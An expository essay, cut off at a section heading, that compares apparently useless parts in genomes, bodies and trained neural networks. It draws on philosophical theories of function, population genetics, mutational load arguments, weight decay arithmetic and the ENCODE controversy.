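# When can we conclude that a part does nothing? Apparent waste in genomes, bodies and neural networks

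## What it means to say that a part does nothing

Biologists and machine-learning researchers both work on systems that nobody assembled piece by piece. Natural selection shaped living things over many generations, and an automatic procedure called gradient descent shapes a neural network through a very large number of small adjustments. Both kinds of system contain parts that look useless. Doolittle and Brunet (2017), in *On causal roles and selected effects*, cite estimates that perhaps 90% of human DNA makes no contribution to survival or reproduction that depends on its sequence. Surgeons take out the appendix, a small pouch at the start of the large intestine, and the patient recovers. In language models, researchers find neurons that stay at zero on every text they try, and attention heads they can switch off with hardly any change in the model's output.

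"Does nothing" is a natural description of all four, but people who argue over such a claim often mean different things by it. Evidence that settles one version of the claim can leave another unresolved.

### The parts in question

DNA is a long molecule built from four chemical units, whose order carries hereditary information. The human genome, the full set of DNA in a cell, has about three billion pairs of these units. A gene is a stretch of DNA that the cell uses to make a useful product, usually a protein. The first step is transcription, in which an enzyme copies the stretch into RNA, a related molecule. For most genes, the cell then uses the RNA to build the protein. A mutation is a change in the DNA sequence, such as a copying error, and offspring can inherit it.

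Junk DNA is DNA with no function for the organism. It is not the same as noncoding DNA, because much DNA codes for no protein but still controls when and where the cell transcribes a gene. Graur, Zheng and Azevedo (2015), in *An Evolutionary Classification of Genomic Function*, list confusing the two as a common error in the medical literature.

A large language model takes in text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability for every token that might come next. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) describes the steps. Each token starts as a vector, a long list of numbers, which at first holds information about that token alone. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads move information between positions, so the vector for "sat" can come to include the fact that "cat" came just before it. Neurons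 then work on each position separately. A neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple rule to the sum. One common rule turns every negative sum into zero, which leaves the neuron silent.

Heads and neurons add their outputs to the token's vector, a running total that researchers call the residual stream. Removing one head takes one term out of a long sum and leaves all the others, which helps to explain why a model can still work without it.

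The weights start as random numbers. During training, the model predicts the next token in existing text, and a number called the loss measures how bad the predictions were. Gradient descent calculates whether a slight increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, then moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. After training, researchers can test what a part contributes by ablating it, which means setting its output to zero, or replacing it with something uninformative, and seeing what changes.

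### What the heart does, and why it is there

The heart pumps blood. It also makes a sound that doctors find useful, but hardly anyone would call making that sound a function of the heart. Philosophers have argued about why since the mid-twentieth century, and have arrived at two quite different concepts of function.

Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, defines a part's function by its role in scientists' explanations of what a complicated system can do. These explanations break the system's capacity down into simpler capacities of its parts, as one might explain an assembly line by listing the task at each station and the order of the tasks. A part x functions as a φ in a system s, relative to an analysis A of the system's capacity to ψ, if and only if x can φ in s and A adequately explains the capacity to ψ partly by citing x's capacity to φ. For example, the heart functions as a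 pump relative to an explanation of how the body moves food, oxygen and wastes around. A part's causal-role function is what it now contributes to some capacity of the whole, regardless of its origin.

It is harder than it seems to exclude the heart's thump as a function. The circulatory system also has a capacity to throb audibly at various tempos, and the heartbeat explains the tempo. Cummins grants this but replies that the explanation is barely worth giving. An analysis is more interesting the simpler the parts' capacities are than the whole's, the more they differ in kind, and the more organisation it takes to get from one to the other. Explaining a noise by a noise meets none of these criteria. Cummins accepts that this makes talk of functions a matter of degree.

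A second drawback is that much depends on which capacity the investigator picks. If the capacity is the progress of a disease, a gene that helps the disease along has a causal role in it. Doolittle, Brunet and colleagues (2014), in *Distinguishing between “Function” and “Effect” in Genome Biology*, worry that a loose use of the concept lets in what they call mere effects, such as a certain laboratory enzyme's ability to cut a certain stretch of DNA. For the same reason, the claim that a part has no causal role is incomplete until someone names the capacity.

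The rival concept, selected-effect function, depends on a part's history. Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that the function of X is Z when X is there because it does Z, and Z results from X's being there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) traces how later philosophers tied that "because" to natural selection. Neander's *Functions as Selected Effects* (1991) defines a trait's proper function as the effect for which natural selection favoured it. Under Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989), an item has a proper function only if it is copied from earlier items that actually performed that function, and exists partly because they did. Hearts meet this condition for pumping but not for thumping, since no ancestor had more offspring because of the noise.

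The two concepts differ on broken parts. A diseased heart may be unable to pump, but for Millikan pumping is still its function, which is why it counts as a diseased heart and not just a lump of muscle. Cummins ties function to capacity, so on his account a heart that cannot pump lacks that function. The concepts also differ on parts with no history. Millikan imagines a molecule-for-molecule double of a person, formed by accident, and concludes that its heart would have no proper function, however well it beat. Many readers will find this hard to accept. Millikan compares the case to fool's gold, which looks like gold but lacks what makes something gold.

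A standard objection to defining function by natural selection is that William Harvey knew what the heart was for in the seventeenth century and had never heard of natural selection. Millikan replies that the definition is theoretical, like the chemist's definition of water as H₂O, and need not match what speakers have in mind. Neander says instead that it captures what biologists mean by "function".

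Cummins raises a more damaging objection to the selected-effects theory. Single-celled animals in fresh water have a structure, the contractile vacuole, that expels excess water. Marine species have the same structure but no excess water to expel. Presumably it is there for the same reason in both, so expelling water cannot be the reason. Mutation produces a structure whether or not it is useful, and selection only determines which of the resulting organisms survive. A defender of the theory can accept that selection doesn't create structures, because the theory needs selection to explain only why a structure spread or persists in a population. That is enough for junk DNA, where the dispute is about whether selection maintains the sequence, not whether selection created it.

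Many philosophers now think that biology needs both concepts of function. Millikan accepts that clouds function as rain producers in the water cycle but denies that they have a function in the sense of a purpose. Palaeontologists can seldom determine the selection pressures on an extinct animal, so they have to work with causal roles. Doolittle (2018), in *We simply cannot go on being so vague about ‘function’*, would accept either concept, "what it does" or "why it is there", and objects only to using evidence for one to refute a claim about the other. Critics made the same objection, as their main complaint, to ENCODE, the project that in 2012 announced a biochemical function for 80.4% of the human genome. Guttinger and Dupré (2016), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The ENCODE Project and the ENCODE Controversy*, report the argument in the project's defence that medical researchers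 want to know which stretches of DNA affect the processes they study, so causal role is the right concept for them regardless of what evolution favoured.

### Five claims in one phrase

A person who says that a part does nothing may mean that it was inactive in every test, that removing it caused no measured loss, that it is redundant because other parts do the same work or can take it over, or that it is left over from an earlier stage of evolution or training. A fifth and stronger claim is that the part has no function of any kind. None of the first four claims establishes the fifth, and a part that fits one of the four may not fit the others.

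A part may seem inactive because the test never triggered it. A neuron that produces output only on Basque verse, for example, would stay inactive through ten million English sentences, and a researcher who had tried nothing else would be wrong to conclude that it does nothing. Activity doesn't prove that a part has a function, either. Transcription is imperfect, and a cell will sometimes copy a stretch of DNA by accident, so transcribed DNA can still be junk.

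If a healthy person's left kidney is removed, the right one goes on cleaning the blood. Ernest Nagel analysed functions as necessary conditions, and on that analysis the left kidney has no function. Cummins shows how strange this is. If anatomists had discovered only the left kidney, everything they said about its function would, on Nagel's analysis, have been false. Anyone who reads too much into an ablation can make the same mistake. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability (the study of how trained networks compute their outputs), defines a component as necessary for a behaviour if removing the component makes the behaviour disappear. By that test the left kidney is unnecessary, and so is any attention head whose work another head can take over.

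The survey pairs necessity with sufficiency. A component is sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. To test for sufficiency, researchers run the model on an input that lacks the relevant information, paste in the component's activity from a run that had it, and check whether the behaviour returns. A redundant attention head can pass this test even if ablating it doesn't change the behaviour, so ablation alone would miss it.

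Removing a part can show no loss because the part is redundant, but also because the experimenter chose a poor measurement. Cummins imagines pigeons with plenty of food, no serious predators and no need to migrate, for which flying wastes energy. Clipping their wings might not reduce the number that survive, even though nothing has taken over the work of the wings. An experimenter who measured only survival would miss the wings' contribution to flight. Some parts can also be removed without loss because they contributed nothing in the first place.

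Susumu Ohno, the geneticist usually credited with the term "junk", first applied it to a kind of leftover, disabled copies of genes, as Palazzo and Gregory recount in *The Case for Junk DNA* (2014). When a gene is present twice, one copy can keep doing the original work while the other collects mutations, and usually one of those mutations disables the spare. But a part that has lost its original function can gain a new one. Penguins inherited their wings from flying ancestors and use them to swim. In 1982, Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba coined the term "exaptation" for traits that serve a use selection did not shape them for, whether it shaped them for another use or not at all. Anatomists call a reduced part "vestigial" if it no longer serves its original function, even if it has a new one.

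Even when we make the boldest claim, that a part has no function, we need to specify for whom. About half of the human genome consists of transposable elements and their remains. Transposable elements are stretches of DNA that can copy themselves to new places in the genome, and some carry genes that help them spread. Doolittle and Brunet say that such elements have functions, "but for themselves, not for us".

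The same authors describe a case in which removing a gene does harm but doesn't show that selection originally favoured the gene for preventing that harm. One gene makes an antitoxin, and a second makes the poison that the antitoxin neutralises. Deleting only the antitoxin gene harms the organism, but deleting both genes does not. If the antitoxin gene was there first, and the second gene's product became poisonous only later, when the antitoxin could already neutralise it, then selection did not originally favour the antitoxin gene for neutralising this poison, although it now removes organisms that lose only that gene. An experimenter who deleted only the antitoxin gene would call it essential, which is true now but probably wasn't before the second gene's product became poisonous.

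Doolittle and Brunet therefore ask three questions about any stretch of DNA. Does it have a detectable effect beyond being there? Does that effect now help the organism survive and reproduce? Did past selection for that effect put the DNA there, or give it its sequence? They point out that most laboratory work answers only the first question.

### Selected effects in a trained network

The causal-role concept of function applies fairly easily to neural networks. Cummins's examples include circuit diagrams and flow charts, and explaining how a model's attention heads and neurons complete a sentence is the same kind of functional analysis. The historical concept is harder to apply because nothing in a network reproduces.

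There is still a fair case for extending it. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training a language model meets the requirement for a selective, evolution-like process. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) treats learning, alongside selection, as a source of functions that a state is supposed to perform. Some philosophers of biology had already loosened the requirement of reproduction for other reasons. An immune system, for example, develops new antibodies within a single life, and Justin Garson's version of the theory accepts differential retention within one organism in place of differential reproduction.

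The arithmetic of training supports the idea that parts of a network can have selected effects. In its plainest form, gradient descent replaces each weight w by w − η·∂L/∂w, where L is the loss, ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. A weight therefore changes only to the extent that it affects the loss. In one respect, this ties structure to effect more closely than evolution does. Cummins objected that mutations arise regardless of what a structure does, whereas gradient descent calculates every change from what the weight does. If a head copies names from earlier in a text, and its weights developed as they did because copying names lowered the loss, it seems reasonable to call copying names its selected effect. Anything else the head does that never affected the loss would be a side effect, like the thump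 of a heart.

The first objection to treating training like natural selection is that Millikan requires copying, whereas a training run alters one set of weights in place, with no rival variants competing. Garson drops this requirement, but then it matters what exactly training retains. Before training starts, engineers decide how many heads and neurons a model will have. A head is there because somebody specified it, so it fails Wright's condition that X is there because it does Z. At best, the values of the head's weights meet the condition, and even weights can fail it. Suppose a neuron turns negative sums into zero, and its sum is negative on every training text. The loss then never corrects the neuron's own weights, so they stay where they are for reasons unrelated to their usefulness.

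It is also somewhat unclear what the selected effects of training could be. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) finds it hard to see how training a model to predict missing words could give it any function that concerns the world beyond the text. This is a serious problem for deciding whether a model's words refer to anything, but it matters less for deciding whether a part does nothing, because a head that only improves predictions about text still does something.

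Later training makes a part's function harder to identify. After training a model to predict the next word, developers usually add a phase that rewards responses rated highly by people or by other models. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) argues that functions can change with use, and gives the example of Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy. A head might get its weights from the first phase of training but serve a different purpose, or none, after the second. Biologists have the same difficulty with feathers, which may have spread because they helped with display or warmth before they helped animals fly. One proposal, from Peter Godfrey-Smith, is to determine a trait's function by recent selection. The equivalent for a network would be the last period of training in which the loss still kept the part's weights in place.

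Both concepts also depend on picking out the right part. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) warns that neurons and attention heads often don't correspond to meaningful roles. One role may be spread over several heads, and one head may contribute to several roles. A similar problem arises in genetics, where Doolittle asks whether a long RNA molecule counts as functional when only a short region at one end matters and an experimenter could delete most of the rest without harm. Likewise, a conclusion about a whole attention head may be true of most of it but not all.

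The analogy with natural selection therefore holds fairly well for a part's weights but badly for its presence, so the existence of a head or neuron in a trained model is no evidence that it was ever useful. Ablation gives evidence about a part's causal role, relative to whatever the experimenter measured, but by itself gives little evidence about the part's history. That history is much easier to study in a network than in a genome, because developers can save copies of a model throughout training, known as checkpoints. A researcher who thinks that training gave a head its weights because the head copied names can examine the checkpoints to find out.

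## Theory: how much useless material evolution and training should leave behind

How much useless DNA a biologist should expect to find depends on how well natural selection removes it. If selection removes nearly all of it, whatever remains in a genome probably does something, and calling it junk requires strong evidence. The burden of proof shifts to those who claim a function if selection leaves most of the waste in place. The same reasoning applies to training and the weights of a network. Theory can't show whether a particular part is useless, but it gives a starting expectation, which for genomes like ours is that a lot of junk will build up.

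### Costs too small for selection to remove

A cell has to copy its useless DNA, and every extra stretch is one more place where a mutation can cause trouble. Palazzo and Kejiou (2022), in *Non-Darwinian Molecular Biology*, report that many molecular biologists therefore reject the idea of junk DNA, because they think natural selection would have removed it. To answer this objection, Palazzo and Kejiou draw on a result that the geneticist Motoo Kimura published in 1968.

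Suppose a mutation reduces its carriers' average number of children by one part in 100,000. The number of children a person has also depends on accidents, infections and luck in finding a partner, and in a small population these outweigh such a tiny disadvantage. The resulting random change in how common a mutation is, called genetic drift, can spread a slightly harmful mutation to every member of a species or eliminate a slightly helpful one.

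Kimura showed that drift determines whether a mutation spreads or disappears when |s| < 1/Nₑ. The selection coefficient s is the proportion by which the mutation raises or lowers the number of offspring. The effective population size Nₑ is roughly the number of individuals that breed and mate at random, and it is usually far smaller than the total population. For humans it is estimated at about 10,000, so selection has little effect on mutations that change the number of offspring by less than about 1 in 10,000. The mutation in the example has a much smaller effect than that. In a species with an effective population of 100 million, selection would almost certainly remove it. The threshold isn't sharp, and drift occasionally spreads mutations whose harm is somewhat above it.

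Kimura and Tomoko Ohta developed this into nearly neutral theory, which treats a large class of slightly harmful and slightly helpful mutations as if they made no difference. This class includes many insertions of useless DNA. Cells also reduce the harm that junk does. The nucleus holds back many faulty or accidental RNA copies before the cell can turn them into harmful proteins, and another system silences transposable elements. Palazzo and Kejiou call these mechanisms global solutions, because each one reduces the harm from many small defects at once and so leaves more of them too slight for selection to remove. They conclude that anyone who says selection favoured a feature should first show that drift and the biases of mutation could not have produced it.

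The theory fits the evidence on proteins better than the evidence on genome size. Galtier (2024), in *Half a Century of Controversy*, finds extensive evidence that species with small effective populations accumulate more slightly harmful changes in their proteins, as the theory predicts. But effective population size is a poor predictor of genome size in bacteria, and the results for animals and plants are mixed. Galtier suggests that some events that change genome size, such as the arrival of an active transposable element, may have effects large enough for selection to act on in any species.

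Even the relationship predicted for proteins can be hard to detect. In 2026, *A Comparative Analysis of Long‐Term Effective Population Sizes Across Eukaryotes* compared effective population size with a standard measure of how many protein-changing mutations escape selection. It found no significant relationship across all the species together until it accounted for whether each species reproduces sexually.

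### Why an onion has more DNA than a person

One set of an onion's chromosomes contains about 16 billion base pairs of DNA, five times as many as a human set. *The Case for Junk DNA* presents the onion test as a challenge to anyone who thinks that most DNA is functional to explain why an onion needs so much more than a human does. The same test could use many other species. A lungfish has about 350 times as much DNA as a pufferfish, and all of the more than 200 salamander species measured have between four and 35 times as much as a human. Within the onion's own genus, genome size varies more than fourfold, and extra sets of chromosomes don't account for the difference.

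The test counts most against general-purpose explanations. If most DNA protected genes from mutation or held chromosomes in shape, closely related plants with similar lives should need similar amounts. The human genome is of average size for a mammal, so it is hard to see why the onion's extra DNA would be junk and ours would not, though that position is consistent.

A better reply is that DNA might matter for its bulk, whatever its sequence, for example by affecting the size of the cell nucleus. In *Structural Mutations Set an Equilibrium Noncoding Genome Fraction*, Luiselli, Banse and colleagues (2025) find little direct evidence that selection on such effects is strong enough to determine genome size. They also ask why genomes don't keep growing forever if useless DNA does so little harm, which the onion test doesn't explain.

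The explanation depends on structural mutations, which delete, copy or rearrange stretches of more than 50 units. The genome in the model is a circle of genes separated by equal gaps of noncoding DNA, which has no effect on the organism. A deletion kills the organism if it removes any part of a gene. A duplication kills it if the new copy lands inside a gene, or includes the start of a gene and so switches on a duplicate. Any other deletion or duplication is harmless.

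Under these rules, harmless duplications are more common than harmless deletions. A deletion has to fit entirely within a gap, whereas a duplication can copy part of a gene as long as it leaves out the start. If the two kinds of mutation occur equally often in a genome with g genes, z_c coding units and z_nc noncoding units, then:

harmless deletions ÷ harmless duplications = z_nc ÷ (z_nc + z_c − g)

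With 2,000 genes, a million coding units and a million noncoding units, the ratio is about one half. Harmless duplications are also longer on average, so the genome tends to grow.

The growth stops because a longer genome breaks more often, and breaks cause structural mutations. An organism with extra DNA is as healthy as its neighbours, but slightly fewer of its offspring will survive. Adding k units of DNA changes fitness by about s = −2kμ, where μ is the rate of each type of structural mutation per unit. If μ is 1 in 10 billion, an extra 1,000 units reduce fitness by about 2 in 10 million. By Kimura's rule, selection can act on that difference in a population of 100 million but not in one of 10,000.

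The two tendencies balance at a share of noncoding DNA that depends on Nₑ × μ and on any bias towards insertions or deletions, but hardly on the number of genes. Luiselli and colleagues think this may be why effective population size has often failed to predict genome size, since researchers have usually compared total amounts of DNA instead of noncoding shares.

The model matches the broad pattern in data from 129 species. Bacteria have a high Nₑ × μ and little noncoding DNA, while organisms whose cells have a nucleus have a lower Nₑ × μ and more noncoding DNA. But the comparison assumes that structural mutations are as common as changes to single units of DNA. Nobody knows their actual rate, because most are so harmful that they vanish before anyone can count them. The model also leaves out transposable elements and unrealistically treats every gene duplication as fatal. It shows that a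 large and stable amount of noncoding DNA can persist without a function, but it isn't evidence that noncoding DNA is useless, because it assumes this from the start.

### How many children would each couple need?

A different argument is that harmful mutations limit how much of the genome can be functional. A mutation can do harm only where the DNA has a function. So the more of the genome is functional, the more harmful mutations each child receives, and the more people must die early or remain childless for selection to remove those mutations as fast as they arise. Mutational load is the resulting loss of average fitness, or success in surviving and reproducing.

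*The Case for Junk DNA* gives a rough estimate of how much of the human genome could be functional, based on how many harmful mutations the species can tolerate. Each person is born with about 70 to 150 new mutations. If the species could tolerate only one harmful mutation per birth, at most about 1% of the genome could be functional. Later models allowed for several slightly harmful mutations per birth, and estimates of 2.1 to 10 per person raise the maximum to about 10%.

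Graur (2017), in *An Upper Limit on the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome*, turned the argument into a number of births. Let w̄ be the average fitness of the population relative to a person with no harmful mutations, n the number of functional sites, and μ the rate of harmful mutation per functional site per generation. Then:

w̄ = (1 − 2μ)ⁿ and F = 1/w̄

F is the average number of children each person must have to keep the population steady, so a couple needs 2F. The formula leaves out how harmful each mutation is because a very harmful mutation does as much total damage over time as a mild one. Selection removes the very harmful mutation after it has affected few people, while the mild one lasts longer and affects many.

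Graur counts 6.114 billion sites, including the copies from both parents. To favor a larger functional fraction, Graur uses the lowest estimate of the human mutation rate and assumes that only 4% of mutations in functional DNA are harmful, which gives μ = 4 × 10⁻¹⁰. If 80% of the genome were functional, as ENCODE announced, F would be 51. Each couple would need 102 children, of whom 100 would die or fail to reproduce. Graur takes F = 2, or four children per couple, as the most a human population could sustain, which limits functional DNA to about 15% of the genome.

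The University of Houston first announced different figures, 15 children per couple and a ceiling of 25% (Kever, *New Limits to Functional Portion of Human Genome Reported*). Graur had left the 2 out of the formula for w̄, and restored it in a *Corrigendum* (2019) after Ben Galeota-Sprung and Paul Sniegowski noticed the omission. Galeota-Sprung, Sniegowski and Ewens then argued in *Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome* (2020) that Graur also counts every site twice, once for each parent's copy, although the 2 in the formula already allows for both. Halving n gives about 14 children and a ceiling of about 28%, close to the first figures because the two mistakes had almost cancelled out.

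Even the lowest mutation rate would require fourteen children per couple, which is still far too many. At more realistic rates, the argument would also rule out a genome that was only 10% functional. Graur cites evidence that about 40% of mutations in protein-coding DNA are harmful. At that percentage, counting each site once, such a genome would require about 23 children per couple. Yet comparisons between species, which a later section examines, suggest that selection preserves between 3% and 15% of the human genome. Graur infers that only a very small share of mutations in functional DNA can be harmful. It seems at least as reasonable to infer that the formula overestimates the number of children needed.

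Galeota-Sprung and colleagues argue that a person with no harmful mutations is not a meaningful standard of comparison. If 5% of the genome is functional and a harmful mutation lowers fitness by 1% in someone with two copies and by 0.5% in someone with one, the average person carries about 320 such mutations. The chance of carrying none is then about e⁻³²⁰, or 1 in 10¹³⁹. The geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky made the same objection in 1957, writing that such people "have never existed on earth", though he granted that they might be supermen.

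Selection acts on differences between people who do exist. In the same example, the luckiest of a billion people would carry about 230 harmful mutations instead of 320, and would have about 1.56 times the average fitness. In general, the fittest person likely to exist has e^(5√(nus)) times the average fitness, where u is the harmful mutation rate per site and s is the harm from two copies. For the imaginary person with no harmful mutations, the figure is e^(2nu). Galeota-Sprung and colleagues calculate both for a population of a billion, with the average set at 1:

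| Functional share of genome | Fittest person likely to exist (s = 0.01) | Person with no harmful mutations |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.56 | 4.95 |
| 10% | 1.88 | 24.45 |
| 50% | 4.11 | 8.9 million |
| 100% | 7.39 | 79 trillion |

Even if the whole genome were functional, the fittest person in a billion would need only about seven times the average fitness. With milder mutations this requirement almost disappears, so any upper limit on the functional share of the genome depends on how harmful mutations are, which Graur's formula leaves out. Galeota-Sprung and colleagues object only to this way of setting a limit. They take no position on how much of the genome is functional, and they regard many of the criticisms of ENCODE as well founded.

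Matheson, Hernández and colleagues (2025), in *Human deleterious mutation rate slows adaptation and implies high fitness variance*, think that this reply understates the load. Based on a study of Europeans, they estimate that a single copy of a new harmful mutation lowers fitness by 0.9% on average, compared with at most 0.5% in the table above. They simulated a population of 20,000 in which each person had between 2 and 10 new harmful mutations, and found that two people would typically differ in fitness by 15% to 40%.

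The simulated population still survived. Drift spread many slightly harmful mutations, but rarer helpful mutations with larger effects made up for them. The harmful mutations did slow the population's adaptation to changes in its surroundings by 13% to 55%. This result makes it hard to argue that a heavy load must drive a species to extinction. It doesn't make the 80% figure plausible, though, because at the mutation rate that Galeota-Sprung and colleagues use, a genome that was 80% functional would give each child about 26 new harmful mutations, far more than Matheson and colleagues simulated. Mutational load is still evidence against very high estimates of functional DNA, but it doesn't set a reliable upper limit.

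### How a useless part becomes indispensable

In all these calculations, a stretch of DNA either has a function or lacks one. But a part can start out useless and become essential without improving anything. Arlin Stoltzfus described this process in 1999 and named it constructive neutral evolution.

*Constructive Neutral Evolution 20 Years Later* (Muñoz-Gómez, Bilolikar and colleagues, 2021) explains the idea with an imaginary clock. A central gear with its own power source drives the hands. The clock then gains a second powered gear, which at first makes no difference. Later, the central gear loses its power. This would have stopped the original clock, but the second gear keeps the hands moving. The clock now needs the second gear to run, although it keeps time no better than before.

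The same thing can happen after a gene is accidentally duplicated. Stoltzfus calls the spare copy an excess capacity, meaning that selection did not favour it and the organism could lose it without harm. While both copies work, a mutation that disables part of one does no damage, so drift can spread it. If the other copy then loses a different part, neither can do the whole job alone, and purifying selection then preserves both. The process seldom reverses, because mutations that break something are much more common than mutations that restore exactly what was lost.

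Cells offer many opportunities for this. *The Constructive Neutral Evolution of Behaviour* (2025) reports about 1.3 million known pairwise interactions between human proteins, and notes that some interactions in biological systems do not affect fitness. An interaction of this neutral kind could become necessary if a later mutation disabled something it happened to back up.

The best evidence comes from experiments that rebuild ancient molecules. Yeast cells have a proton pump with a ring of ten protein subunits. The ring contains two kinds of subunit in most organisms with a cell nucleus, but three in fungi. Researchers reconstructed an ancestral version and tested it in living yeast. They found that the third kind had become essential because the subunits had lost complementary surfaces for binding to one another, and that the pump had gained no new ability. Muñoz-Gómez and colleagues contrast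 this with haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood. The pairing of two haemoglobin subunits may have been neutral, but the next step, from two to four, immediately brought useful new properties.

Most of the other proposed examples remain speculative. Muñoz-Gómez and colleagues admit that the theory is still largely verbal, with no mathematics to predict how often the process should occur, and that nobody knows whether the excess capacities themselves reduce fitness. Even so, the pump, like the antitoxin gene, shows that removing a part can do harm even if selection never favoured the part for preventing that harm. The clock raises a further difficulty for anyone who says that a part does nothing, because its second gear became essential without changing when something else broke.

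### What happens to a weight that training never uses

The fate of an unused weight in a network is easier to calculate. Developers usually combine gradient descent with weight decay, a rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With g_t for the gradient ∂L/∂w at step t, η for the step size as before (the learning rate) and λ for the strength of the decay, the update becomes:

w_(t+1) = w_t − η·g_t − η·λ·w_t

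Suppose that the gradient is zero at every step, as it is for the weights of a neuron that stays silent throughout training. Without decay, such a weight keeps its starting value. With decay, each step multiplies the weight by (1 − ηλ), so after t steps:

w_t = (1 − ηλ)^t · w_0

With a learning rate (η) of 0.0003 and a weight decay (λ) of 0.1, each step removes 0.003% of the weight. The weight halves in ln 2 ÷ (ηλ), or about 23,000 steps, and after 100,000 steps about 5% is left. Developers usually lower the learning rate during training, which slows the shrinking. If the rate falls steadily to zero over those 100,000 steps, about 22% is left.

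A weight that is still large after many halving times is therefore evidence of use, provided that decay applied to it (developers often exempt some weights) and that it is much larger than anything that could remain of its starting value. Some gradient must then have kept it from decaying. In plain gradient descent, the weight settles where the gradient and the decay balance, at an average gradient of −λw. For a weight of 0.5 and a decay of 0.1, that is −0.05, so raising the weight by 0.01 would lower the training loss by about 0.0005.

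If a weight is still large despite decay, that is evidence that it was useful during roughly the last few tens of thousands of steps, since decay would have shrunk it if it had been useful only earlier. The model still might not perform worse without it, because other parts might take over. A small weight may also be in use, since the task may require only a small one. Without decay, a zero average gradient does not distinguish a useless weight from a useful one that has reached its best value.

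The inference is much weaker in a real language model, partly because of normalisation layers, which rescale a vector to a standard size before the next computation. If a set of weights feeds directly into such a layer, doubling all of them leaves the output unchanged. Decay can then shrink the whole set without affecting what the model does. As the weights shrink, their gradient grows in proportion, and it acts at right angles to the weights, so each step lengthens them slightly. Writing |W| for the length of the set of weights taken as a vector, and |g| for the length of its gradient, the length settles where:

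|W|² ≈ η|g|² ÷ (2λ)

This formula does not include a weight's usefulness, so even gradients that vary at random from one batch of text to the next will keep the weights from shrinking to zero.

Other parts of a transformer can compensate for a weight's size even when the weight does not feed directly into a normalisation layer. If a neuron passes positive sums on unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, halving its incoming weights and constant term while doubling its outgoing weights does not change the model's behaviour. A researcher who looks at only the incoming or only the outgoing weights could therefore mistake an important neuron for a negligible one.

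Adaptive optimisers cause a more serious problem. AdamW, a common choice for language models, divides each weight's gradient by a running measure of its recent size, so a weight with a tiny effect on the loss can move as fast as one with a large effect. If the gradient is tiny but always has the same sign, the weight grows until decay balances the steps, at a size of about 1/λ, which is 10 in this example. If the gradient's sign is random, the weight drifts randomly, and its typical size is about √(η/2λ), or 0.04, which is about twice the typical size of the starting weights in many language models. Under AdamW, then, a large weight shows that the gradient was consistent, but is weak evidence that the weight mattered much.

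AdamW applies weight decay separately from the gradient, so a weight whose gradient is exactly zero still halves in about 23,000 steps. With Adam, the older optimiser on which AdamW is based, developers often added the decay to the gradient. Adam then enlarges the decay when it rescales the gradient, and an unused weight can shrink almost to nothing within a few hundred steps. To treat a weight's size as evidence, one therefore needs to know the optimiser and its settings, and preferably the weight's starting value, which an early checkpoint may preserve.

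### Where training differs from selection

Weight decay resembles selection against useless DNA, but it has no equivalent of the 1/Nₑ rule. It shrinks an unused weight at the same rate however little harm that weight does, and it also shrinks useful weights unless the gradient offsets the decay. Random variation between batches acts somewhat like genetic drift. Unlike a species' population size, though, batch size is a choice, and developers can increase it to reduce this variation.

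Useless material also originates differently in genomes and networks. A genome acquires junk over time, as genes duplicate and transposable elements copy themselves. A network has all its weights before training begins, and some may never become useful. Weight decay can bring the unused ones close to zero, but it doesn't remove the neuron or head they belong to, and the computer still multiplies by them. Luiselli and colleagues can look for an equilibrium because their genomes grow and shrink, whereas an ordinary network stays the same size.

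Mutational load has no counterpart in training either. The argument depends on continual random damage in proportion to the amount of functional DNA, and gradient descent does not damage weights at random. It therefore sets no limit on how many of a network's weights can be useful, though this doesn't show that most of them are. Constructive neutral evolution may apply better to networks, since one attention head can come to depend on another that was once dispensable. But training adjusts both heads together to lower the loss, so such a dependence probably comes with some improvement more often than it does in a cell.

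## Activity as evidence: ENCODE and random DNA

Theory can't identify which stretches of a genome are junk, but researchers can look at what the DNA does inside living cells. ENCODE (the Encyclopedia of DNA Elements) has done this on a very large scale, starting with 1% of the human genome in 2003 and moving on to the rest in 2007. When the project announced the 80.4% figure in 2012, much of the press treated it as the end of junk DNA.

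### How ENCODE reached 80.4%

The researchers combined 1,640 data sets from 147 types of human cell. Some tests detected RNA, which shows that the cell has transcribed the matching DNA. Others measured features of chromatin, the DNA and protein that make up a chromosome. Cells wind their DNA around proteins called histones and attach small chemical groups to the histones, in patterns that differ between active and inactive regions. ENCODE mapped up to 12 of these histone marks in 46 cell types. It also found 2.89 million places, across 125 cell types, where the packaging was loose enough for an enzyme to cut the DNA easily. Further experiments located the places where 119 proteins attach to DNA. Most of these proteins were transcription factors, which turn the transcription of genes up or down.

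ENCODE called a stretch of DNA functional if it encoded a defined product, such as a protein or an RNA molecule, or if it showed a "reproducible biochemical signature", such as an attached protein. One such result in one type of cell was enough. The different kinds of activity overlap, and they contributed very unequally to the total:

| What counts as activity | Share of the genome |
|---|---|
| RNA | 62% |
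| Histone marks | 56.1% |
| Loosely packed DNA | 15.2% |
| Attached proteins | 8.1% |
| Any of these | 80.4% |
| Any of these, leaving out RNA and the broad histone marks | 44.2% |
| Only the exact spots where a protein appears to touch the DNA | 8.5% |

Much of the RNA came from introns, stretches inside a gene that the cell transcribes along with the rest and then cuts out of the RNA. Only 31% of the transcribed DNA lay between genes. Protein-coding genes, including their introns, cover about a third of the genome, while the parts that specify proteins cover 1.22%. Under ENCODE's definition, a long intron counts as functional along its whole length because the cell transcribes it on the way to the next coding part.

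Pooling results from many cell types also raised the total. In the most thoroughly studied types, loosely packed sites covered an average of 1.0% of the genome in each type but 3.9% across all of them. ENCODE's researchers thought their totals were too low, since they had tested few specialised cells and had probably found only about half of the loosely packed sites. But if DNA is sometimes active by accident, testing more cells will find more accidental activity as well as more functional sites.

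### From activity to function

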